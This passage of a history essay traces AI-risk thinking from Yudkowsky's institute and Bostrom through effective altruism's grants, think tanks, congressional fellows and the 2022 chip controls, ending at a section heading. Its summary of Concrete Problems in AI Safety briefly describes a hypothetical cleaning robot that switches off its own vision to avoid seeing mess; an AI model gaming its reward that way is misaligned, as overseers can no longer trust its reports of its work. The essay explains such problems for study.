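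President Trump then nominated O'Neill to lead the NSF, the agency behind the 2002 report on converging technologies. He would have been its first director who was neither a scientist nor an engineer. Scientific organisations asked for a public hearing but never got one, and two Democratic senators repeated the request in November, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Baldwin Call on Chair Cassidy to Hold Hearing* (2026). On 18 November 2026 the Senate health committee cancelled its vote on O'Neill after its Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, decided to oppose him. Knott (*Senate Committee Cancels Vote on NSF Director*, 2026) quotes Cassidy as saying that O'Neill "did not do enough to stand up for science" at the CDC, and that his role in Monarez's firing raised doubts about his independence.

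None of Cassidy's stated reasons concerned ageing or transhumanism. O'Neill rose with the help of powerful allies, but what he did for one of them kept him from getting the next job. Democrats take control of Congress on 3 January, so Republicans have little time left to revive the nomination.

The department's attention to ageing has so far outlasted O'Neill's time there. In April 2026, two months after O'Neill's removal, the director of ARPA-H said that the agency had shifted towards longevity, among other subjects (Robles, 2026, *ARPA-H Refocuses To Embrace MAHA Priorities*). MAHA is short for Kennedy's slogan, "Make America Healthy Again". Longevity advocates have therefore got some of what they wanted into a federal research programme, but under a slogan that the next administration will have little reason to keep.

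## Rationalists and the academic restatement of AI risk, 2000 to 2016

Bostrom could voice his worries about AI as an Oxford academic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did as much to spread them, had no degree or university post. In 2000, as a self-taught 20-year-old, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. The institute originally aimed to speed up the development of AI, but Yudkowsky came to fear that a machine much more intelligent than people could be a disaster for them, and from 2005 the institute worked on how to prevent that.

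The rationalist community formed around Yudkowsky's writing. According to *Rationalists*, Kleske's (2026) critical introduction to the movement, Yudkowsky began blogging in 2006 on Overcoming Bias, which he shared with Robin Hanson, the economist from the Extropians' list. In 2009 he started LessWrong. His hundreds of essays on probability, cognitive biases, quantum mechanics and AI became known as the Sequences, and the community expected newcomers to read them. He also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very popular fan fiction in which Harry is a strict empiricist. Many of its chapters referred readers to LessWrong.

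### The argument, and how it sounded

The institute's case began with an idea from 1965. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues explain in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the mathematician I. J. Good expected machines to become smart enough to make themselves smarter. Each improvement would help them find the next, and they would soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and later writers called it the singularity.

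A critic wrote one of the clearest short versions of the rest. Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, summarised the institute's beliefs roughly like this:

1. In the next 20 to 100 years, someone may build a machine vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way.
2. The machine will probably have a goal and try to achieve it as fully as it can.
3. It will be powerful enough to reshape the world to suit that goal, and people will not be able to stop it.
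4. The things people value are a tiny part of what a machine could aim for. Unless its makers take great care, its goal will clash with human values, and it will in effect wipe out humanity.
5. Researchers therefore need to work out how to make an AI "Friendly" before anyone builds one this powerful.

Outsiders had several reasons to stop reading before step five. The argument reached them through blog posts and fan fiction, not journals. The word "singularity" sounded like science fiction, and the San Francisco Chronicle described the institute's first annual conference, the Singularity Summit, as a coming-out party for transhumanism. The jargon was another barrier. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of a list of statements he denied, Caplan agreed that AIs would not be "automatically nice" but found other parts too "jargony" to know whether he agreed. Scientific American's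 *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* grouped Yudkowsky's beliefs with the resurrection of Jesus as "preposterous" things that smart people believe.

LessWrong's best-known embarrassment began in 2010, when a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it. The ban made the idea famous and let critics portray the community as a sect frightened by its own thought experiments. The idea became known as "Roko's basilisk", after a mythical reptile that kills anyone who looks at it.

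But the odd material also brought people in. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's director in 2011, thought the Harry Potter story was surprisingly good at getting the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists. The institute also had a few admirers in industry. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, quoted a Google developer who had told others in the field to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

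### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and donors kept asking about the institute. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame many people laughed off the discussion. But he did not think the institute was a good use of donors' money, and in May 2012 he explained why in a long post on LessWrong.

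Karnofsky's first objection was that the plan left no room for experiments. Even if the institute designed a Friendly AI and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of catastrophe at more than 90%. Complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and by the institute's own reasoning one small error could be fatal.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. A tool such as Google Maps works out a good route and displays it but does not drive the car, whereas an agent carries out whatever action it rates best. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected very intelligent AI to do so too, and people could then use it to help design safe agents. In any case, he expected technology to change so much in the meantime that existing theories of Friendliness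 would become irrelevant, and some of the institute's work seemed to him "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

Karnofsky's doubts about the organisation were just as damaging. For a group that claimed to be working on the fate of humanity, it had published little and won few impressive endorsements. Its staff seemed to think they were unusually rational, but they had no achievements to show it. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, when its annual budget was $541,080. He thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, but he advised donors who cared about it to set their money aside until a better organisation appeared.

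Muehlhauser had read a draft and told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not answered clearly in anything the institute had written. Yudkowsky admitted in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that he "didn't have the ability to run this organization". Muehlhauser recalled that when he took over, he telephoned the institute's advisers, and most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. According to a comment on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser's longer answer, the board had expected donors to punish it for disclosing the theft but did so anyway, partly because it felt it owed them honesty. The admissions seem to have helped, since Karnofsky counted Muehlhauser's as a significant point in the institute's favour.

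Muehlhauser conceded less on tools and agents. He argued that agents are more powerful, so even if the first six teams carefully built tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. A systems administrator in the comments described the same progression on a small scale, in which someone writes a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, gives it the power to act. Both views have held up fairly well. The first widely used general AI systems mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky had expected, but companies then turned them into agents because agents could do more of the work.

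### A new name and more mathematics

By the time of the critique, the institute had already consolidated its bank accounts, and several people were checking them regularly. A bigger change came in December 2012, when Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Singularity Summit, and the institute agreed to give up its own name to avoid confusion.

MIRI (2013) announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in January. The sale had forced the institute to rename itself, and it chose a deliberately vague name because researchers had said in its market research that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The mission stayed the same. In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a LessWrong reader was glad to lose the old name's "weird initial associations".

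MIRI also gave up most of its outreach to concentrate on research, and left teaching rationality to a separate charity. Its first research workshop, in November 2012, had only four participants, whom MIRI (2013) lists as Yudkowsky, two people from Google, and Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky still planned to describe the field's open problems informally, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft". But Nate Soares, who became director in 2015, reported in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares* that he had worked on a dozen papers in about a year.

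*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Muehlhauser with making MIRI more professional and improving its relations with AI researchers. He then joined Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, and wrote its study faulting cryonicists and nanotechnology promoters for seeking publicity too early, a criticism that could also be made of MIRI when he ran it. Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, came round to funding MIRI. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

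### From extinction to a broken vase

MIRI's reforms made the institute more respectable, but making the subject respectable took people with much higher standing. This had begun in a small way before 2014. Bostrom co-edited the 2008 Oxford University Press book in which Yudkowsky set out his case, and the two wrote a handbook chapter together. The chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses in mild terms how to ensure that AIs more intelligent than people "use their advanced intelligence for good rather than ill". By 2012 the leading AI textbook, co-written by Stuart Russell of Berkeley, gave three and a half pages to AI risk.

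Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) then presented the argument at length as academic philosophy. Its "orthogonality thesis" is that a machine could combine high intelligence with almost any goal. Its "instrumental convergence" argument is that machines with very different goals would still tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources. These ideas overlap heavily with the institute's, and Bostrom kept the risk of extinction in the argument. In a newspaper article that May, Stephen Hawking, Russell and two other scientists also warned that creating AI might be the last big event in human history unless people learned how to avoid the risks.

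In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that later funded some of Bostrom's research, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about long-term risk. An accompanying open letter called for research on how to benefit from AI "while avoiding the potential pitfalls". Almost any AI researcher could agree with that, and 8,600 people signed. Elon Musk gave the charity $10 million for research grants.

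One of those grants supported Christiano, who had attended MIRI's first workshop and was now a co-author of the paper that took the restatement furthest. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote as six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Their subject was accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from the poor design of AI systems. A fictional robot that cleans offices illustrated five problems:

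- It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision.
- It might throw away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers, because its designers cannot afford to have people check every decision.
- While trying out new ways to mop, it might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
- Habits that were safe in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

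The vase is a restatement of Yudkowsky's most famous claim. In his chapter of the 2008 book, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Amodei and colleagues wrote that a goal covering only one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects". In both cases the machine does harm because its goal leaves something out:

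| | Original (2008) | Restatement (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | A superintelligence with molecular nanotechnology | A cleaning robot |
| What its goal leaves out | People | A vase |
| The result | Everyone dies | The vase breaks |
| The remedy | Make AI Friendly before it becomes this powerful | Run experiments on current systems |

Yudkowsky's original argument needed an extra premise, that the machine would be too powerful for anyone to stop. It also relied on Drexler's nanotechnology, which many chemists had rejected. A reader could accept everything about the cleaning robot and still think Yudkowsky was wrong about extinction, so the restatement won agreement for a weaker claim.

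Amodei and colleagues acknowledged the larger worry. They cited both Yudkowsky and Bostrom, said the risk of larger accidents was harder to gauge, and hoped their research would help with long-term risks as well as immediate ones. But they thought discussing extreme scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation, and they expected AI to be "overwhelmingly beneficial". They also had a good scientific reason to choose smaller problems, because researchers could run experiments on them. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that nobody could test the institute's theories, and they thanked him in their paper for helpful discussions.

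The paper gave the originators little credit. It lists MIRI under "Futurist Community" and describes its work as more philosophical, with little focus on modern machine learning. Yet the paper drew a fair amount on that community. Christiano contributed to it, and the acknowledgements include another participant in MIRI's four-person workshop. The section on side effects cites an informal 2012 post by Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute, and blog posts by two of the co-authors inspired other parts. The argument was still coming from blogs, although the title page now listed Google Brain and OpenAI as affiliations.

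*Practically-A-Book Review*, a later essay on the Astral Codex Ten blog, describes how "the hobbyhorse of a few weird transhumanists" became a "medium-sized respectable field" with safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. The restatement made it easier for researchers to join the field without endorsing the transhumanists' other beliefs. Rapid progress in AI must have helped too, because it made powerful machines easier to imagine. In March 2016, three months before the paper appeared, DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players.

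The White House also took notice in its October 2016 report on AI, which discussed safety but concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. The community had got its subject into a government document without persuading the government that it was urgent. MIRI later went back to warning plainly about extinction.

### Overpopulation on Mars

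Many AI researchers remained unconvinced. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that the danger is far away and that nobody can usefully work on it yet.

The first part has aged badly, because AI has improved much faster than the comparison suggested. The second part was more reasonable at the time, and resembles Karnofsky's remark about Facebook. *Concrete Problems* answered the second part well by listing work that researchers could start immediately. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the paper's cleaning robot example to explain safety problems.

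But neither faster progress nor research on cleaning robots can show that AI will kill everyone. In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky pointed out that people are vastly more intelligent than mosquitoes, care nothing for their welfare and would like to be rid of them, but have not managed it. The analogy is only mildly reassuring, since people have driven many other species extinct without trying. Still, it shows that superior intelligence alone was not enough to support step three of the institute's argument, that nobody could stop the machine.

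Other critics thought the restated version was too narrow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the original paper's problems to real cases and looks for what the framework does not adequately address. The original definition of an accident starts from what a designer had in mind, so it poorly fits harm that the designer foresaw and accepted.

### Who counts as a safety researcher

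The field's mixed origins still affect how people define it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) identifies three definitions in use. The broadest counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The second limits the field mainly to catastrophes that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say this definition is as old as the phrase "AI safety" and cite MIRI as an influential early example. The third treats AI safety as a branch of engineering, which would exclude much of the theoretical work that started the field, including Bostrom's arguments about the goals intelligent machines would have.

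Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite *Concrete Problems* as an example of the broad definition, but the paper also drew boundaries around the field. It put the futurists in one outside category and privacy and fairness in another, called "related problems". Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported research on those subjects, so this was much gentler than the cryobiologists' treatment of cryonicists. But it left people who studied biased algorithms outside AI safety, even though the field's name seemed to cover their work.

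These boundaries matter because they influence who gets grants and whom officials consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the example of two papers that report similar experiments on existing AI models. If only one connects its results to future catastrophes, only that one may count as safety research, although the findings are equally useful. They also point out that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, since both were in its training data. They favor the broad definition, and want research on bias and research on catastrophe to appear at the same conferences and compete for funding on merit.

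Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a strong case for including both kinds of researcher, but their argument that this would reduce harm most is nearly true by definition, because it assumes that a broad field would fund whatever prevents the most harm. In practice, funders would have to compare harms that are already happening with a catastrophe whose probability nobody can measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophe would not rank above work on present harms. Yudkowsky's supporters had started from the opposite view, and by 2016 some of them had large sums to spend on preventing catastrophe.

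## Effective altruism's grants, fellowships and think tanks, 2009 to 2025

Much of that money came from effective altruists, who had earned their reputation through far less controversial work. Karnofsky's charity evaluator, GiveWell, looked for charities with measured results, preferably from randomised trials, and estimated how much good each one did per dollar. Its top-recommended charities provided mosquito nets against malaria, pills against parasitic worms, and cash grants to poor people in Africa. Anyone could check the trials, and people could support this work without having a view on superintelligence. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) describes how the movement built a formidable reputation on it, with members cast as "charity nerds" who lived cheaply so that they could give more away.

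The same habit of ranking causes led effective altruists to AI. 80,000 Hours, the movement's career advice organisation, rates problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, as the researcher Shazeda Ahmed explains in Overthink's *Episode 101*. Malaria is important and tractable, but many people already work on it. Hardly anyone was working to prevent an AI catastrophe in the early 2010s, so people who thought AI might kill everyone, and that research could help, could rank it above malaria. Since 2016, AI and other existential risks have consistently topped 80,000 Hours' list of the world's most pressing problems.

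Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in the same year. It gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It kept funding global health, which still got more of its money than AI did in 2019. One later list of its grants includes both a mosquito net trial in Côte d'Ivoire and a $5 million gift to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the US government.

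### Did the movement hide its priorities?

Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading effective altruists' online forums without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 documents and based her paper on 4,836 of them. She argues that from the start the movement's popular books and articles were about global poverty, while on the forums its leaders and most committed members cared more about AI and existential risk, an agenda she traces to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and other transhumanists. Phrases such as "doing good" were vague enough to cover both. The poverty work brought in recruits and credibility, and some of the recruits then moved on to AI. William MacAskill himself wrote in 2012 that recruits usually arrived with an interest in poverty or animals and often came to accept arguments about existential risk later.

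An obvious objection is that the movement published all this. Gleiberman's study used only public sources, including MacAskill's remark. 80,000 Hours posted its rankings online. Leaders also complained publicly of being misunderstood. In 2020 Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote that outsiders wrongly thought effective altruism was about giving as much as possible to proven poverty charities. Gleiberman herself says the agenda was "hidden in plain sight".

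This answers the charge of secrecy well, but is less convincing against the charge that newcomers heard about the respectable cause first. Members wrote many guides on how to present effective altruism to different audiences, and worried about spending their "weirdness points", the limited number of odd beliefs that listeners will tolerate from one person. The movement's organisations were also not always forthcoming. In October 2022 Gleiberman asked the Centre for Effective Altruism to confirm that it had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for about £15 million. The centre asked why she wanted to know and then stopped replying, so she got the deeds from the land registry.

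Gleiberman's account also fits some people better than others. Karnofsky, who had more say than most over where the money went, spent years recommending health charities and publicly criticised Yudkowsky's institute before deciding to fund it. If arguments about AI persuade people who first joined out of concern about malaria, the result will look like a recruitment funnel whether or not anyone designed one. Ahmed recommends Gleiberman's work but says that most of the people she has interviewed are "very earnest", and wonders how many of them knew about the two levels when they joined.

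### From a grant to a desk in the Senate

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy made its largest early policy grant, giving Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, governments would face growing demands to act on AI, and the details of what they did could matter a great deal. Nobody could predict those details yet, so Open Philanthropy considered good advice the best investment.

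CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. He had also worked in global health, and Open Philanthropy believed he shared its interest in doing good as cost-effectively as possible. Most senior staff came from places such as the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and one came from Open Philanthropy. Officials already cared about CSET's subject, technology and national security, and those who would have ignored a blog post about superintelligence could comfortably take a briefing from these people.

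CSET also gave rise to a fellowship. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped launch the centre, noticed that applicants who understood AI usually had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a training programme, which became the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022. Zwetsloot explained how it works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023):

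1. Open Philanthropy and other donors fund Horizon.
2. Horizon picks people who know about AI, biotechnology or similar fields, and gives them about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy gets made.
3. Fellows and possible hosts talk to each other. If both agree, the fellow works full-time in a think tank, an agency or a congressional office for a year or two.
4. Horizon covers the salary, which in 2023 was $105,000 for most fellows. A law of 1970 allows nonprofits to do this for government offices.
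5. Horizon helps fellows find permanent jobs in policy afterwards.

Horizon fellows can help draft legislation and explain technology to members of Congress. Those who start at a think tank can spend their second year in government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, says that everyone who had completed the fellowship so far had remained in policy or public service.

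Open Philanthropy spent $2,869,940 on the first cohort of 15 fellows. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, and the other five went to a senator's office, a Senate subcommittee, the Pentagon, the health department and the government's cybersecurity agency.

Matheny meanwhile left CSET for the Biden White House and became head of RAND in 2022, and more grants followed. Most of the figures below come from Open Philanthropy's pages on CSET and on RAND (April 2023, October 2023, 2024 and later). Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) is the source for the biosecurity gift, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* is the source for Horizon's 2023 income.

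| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million | Launch |
| CSET | January and August 2021 | $46.9 million | General support |
| Horizon's first fellows | 2022 | $2.9 million | Training, placements and running costs |
| Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million | Support from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
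| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, research, its graduate school and a China centre |
| RAND | 2024 onwards | $16 million in four gifts | Mostly the same, plus a technology and security centre |

Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's money, though the centre had other donors, including the Hewlett Foundation. The centre produced more than 120 reports in its first three years, according to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper.

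The British counterparts were smaller and formed around research institutes more than fellowships. Bostrom's institute at Oxford had sent junior researchers into government, and its governance team had become an independent centre. Open Philanthropy gave £563,600 to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre. In 2023 Politico wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. But Britain had no law on advanced AI at the time, so these researchers influenced policy advice more than regulation itself.

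### What the conservative lawyers had done

Luke Muehlhauser handled the grant that launched CSET and recommended most of the gifts to RAND. He had studied the American conservative legal movement in his history of young fields for Open Philanthropy. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended the movement's seminars, including the future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas. The movement's own fellowship paid for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows got academic jobs, mostly in law schools.

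The movement's donors backed individuals they trusted and accepted goals that were hard to measure. Open Philanthropy similarly let Matheny decide how RAND would spend its gifts, and wrote in 2019 that it would have to reconsider supporting CSET if he left. He had left by August 2021, but Open Philanthropy still gave CSET another $38.9 million.

The law and economics seminars taught judges who already had lifetime appointments and the power to decide cases, while Horizon places a few dozen people, many of them young, in offices where somebody else makes the decisions. Conservative foundations put at least $4.45 million into law and economics between 1985 and 1989, or a little over $9 million in 2017 money, about a sixth of what it cost to launch CSET. The lawyers openly sought to change the law in a particular direction, whereas Horizon says it takes no policy positions.

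### The chip controls of October 2022

The export controls that the US Commerce Department issued on 7 October 2022 are the best candidate for a policy that this network shaped. They restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* says the controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. Its evidence is that senior White House figures well placed to write the rules had come from CSET, where they had spoken and written at length about using export rules to slow China's progress in AI.

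Matheny oversaw policy on technology and national security at the White House, but he had moved to RAND by the time the rules came out. Tarun Chhabra, a CSET fellow, became the National Security Council's senior director for those issues. Saif Khan, who had studied the chip industry for CSET, and Ben Buchanan, one of its founding fellows, also joined the White House staff.

Khan had made the argument in a 2020 paper with Carrick Flynn, a CSET colleague. Only a few companies, mainly in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, made the machines needed to produce advanced chips. If those countries jointly restricted the machines, China would have to keep buying its best chips from democracies, which could then refuse to sell them for harmful uses.

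But many people with no connection to effective altruism wanted controls too. In 2020 the first Trump administration had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American tools, and had pressed the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Matheny was a member, so the commission had some connection to the network, but most of the others had come from technology companies, universities and government. Three weeks before the new rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

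Some controls would therefore probably have come without CSET. Its former staff most likely affected the details, because they knew which parts of the supply chain China could not easily replace. The L5 Society also won its fight over the Moon Treaty alongside stronger interests, but it lobbied from outside government, whereas CSET's former staff held the relevant posts.

The outcome is awkward for Open Philanthropy, which warned on its page about the 2019 grant that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much more likely. According to the Washington Examiner, effective altruists who support the controls argue that China wants AI for its military and has few guardrails on research, so it is safer if China has fewer chips. That may be right, but Jacobin complains that the controls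 increased hostility between the United States and China, and hostility drives arms races.

At an internal RAND meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House order on AI. The government announced the new controls, which tightened the 2022 rules, that same month. As head of RAND, Matheny had reason to tell the staff that their work mattered, so his remark is better evidence of what RAND was trying to do than of how much difference it made.

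### Exposure and defence

Politico described the network to a wider audience in October 2023. Horizon fellows were working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the Senate majority leader on AI legislation. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI. Blumenthal's office would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

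Politico also obtained an April 2023 email in which Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, sent several people a detailed licensing proposal. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made the request because the document was not final.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, criticised the network's focus on extinction, which she thought would distract Congress from harms that AI was already doing, such as bias and misinformation. She also thought licences would protect the leading companies from competition. Two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had close ties to the funder. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on its board. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said that congressional fellows should not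 work on issues in which their funders have an interest.

Defenders said that the practice was ordinary, the funding was disclosed and the fellows were independent. Other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for technical fellows in Congress. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, and Horizon lists its fellows on its website. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk, lets the host office decide what a fellow does, and turns down donors who want particular policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy's spokesman argued that licensing rules would burden the largest companies most, because only they were building the models the rules covered.

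The practice is ordinary, although the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian criticized it, comparing it to Eric Schmidt's network in Washington. The funding was disclosed, but a lawmaker hearing from a think tank, a fellow and a witness would have had to look up all three to learn that they shared a funder. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

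The evidence on independence is mixed. According to a 2022 document about the fellowship, it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but it also valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on effective altruism's own opportunities board, places the programme under global catastrophic risks. If Horizon advertises where people who hold the movement's beliefs look for jobs, it can recruit them without screening for belief. But one early fellow helped run the government's free COVID test programme, and other fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI.

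Greed is the least convincing explanation of the funder's motives. Karnofsky was writing about the risks of AI a decade before anyone could invest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz has promised to put any returns from the company back into philanthropy. But Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and people can favour a company run by their friends and relatives without expecting to make money from it.

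Some officials also thought the press exaggerated the network's importance. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat in early 2024 that many officials had worked on AI long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". He rejected the idea that anyone had duped these officials.

When the Washington Examiner returned to Horizon in November 2025, Republicans controlled the government, and the main complaint had shifted from the fellows helping big AI companies, which had worried Politico's critics, to export controls, which reduce American chipmakers' sales. The Examiner found that one fellow had supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had studied them at the agency that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had also hosted a fellow. In August 2025 he introduced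 the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped.

According to the Examiner, Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken some too. That makes it hard to call the programme partisan. If the fellows do share an agenda, they have been unusually successful at finding hosts on both sides.

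### A small world

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how the community behind these institutions sustains itself, and published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in 2024. They began with the grants of the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, then followed the community's online activity and interviewed people in it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the result as an ethnography. It identifies four mechanisms:

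- **Online community and career advice.** Newcomers discuss AI risk on web forums, and 80,000 Hours directs them to jobs where they can work on it.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause disaster. Short estimates make the work feel urgent.
- **Research papers.** Researchers often post their work on forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly.
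- **Prizes.** Competitions pay people to work on questions that the community considers important.

Ahmed and her colleagues call the result an epistemic community, though they require only shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, not the recognised expertise that Haas required. Their looser definition suits a group whose expertise is still in dispute, but it also means that we can learn little from the label about the group's standing with officials.

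The study explains how people join and why they stay better than it measures what they achieve. It did not compare the community with other policy networks, many of which also have forums, favoured funders and job boards. Starting from one donor's grants probably made the community look more unified than it was, because people who shared that donor's views were more likely to get the money. The researchers are not neutral either. Ahmed has described much of the field's work as speculative and complained that its leading figures never have to say what everyone stands to lose if they are wrong.

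Some insiders share the worry about insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. A small circle of similar donors also funds many of the programmes that train researchers. Researchers, funders and company staff in the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, friends and sometimes homes. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues. A common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

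Working this way has advantages. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Academics had also dismissed the subject for years, so the community could hardly have waited for them. But a group that mostly reads its own members' work may miss mistakes its members share, and officials who consult several of its think tanks may believe they are getting independent opinions.

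Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, disagrees that the community is insular. He argues that it has members in many countries and disciplines, including people who build AI and would lose money if governments restricted it. This is true of the people who worry about AI, a group that had grown quickly by 2024, but much less true of those who fund the research. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

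## Scientists' warnings, summits and a vetoed law, 2023 to 2024

The AI safety community already had researchers, think tanks and funded fellows in place when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, millions of people had tried a program that could write essays and computer code. Politicians needed a view on it, but few had anyone to ask. When Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, joined Britain's technology department in June 2023 to run a new AI taskforce, its roughly 1,500 civil servants included only one researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. That researcher had paused a PhD to take the job, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023).

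Haas observed that officials look for experts after shocks like this one. They could also find expertise outside the safety community. European Union legislators had been working on an AI law for about five years, and many academics studied bias and surveillance. But most of these people had worked on systems already in use, while politicians in 2023 were alarmed by how fast the technology was improving. People who had worried about superintelligence for 20 years had started thinking about that problem earlier.

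### Two ways to warn

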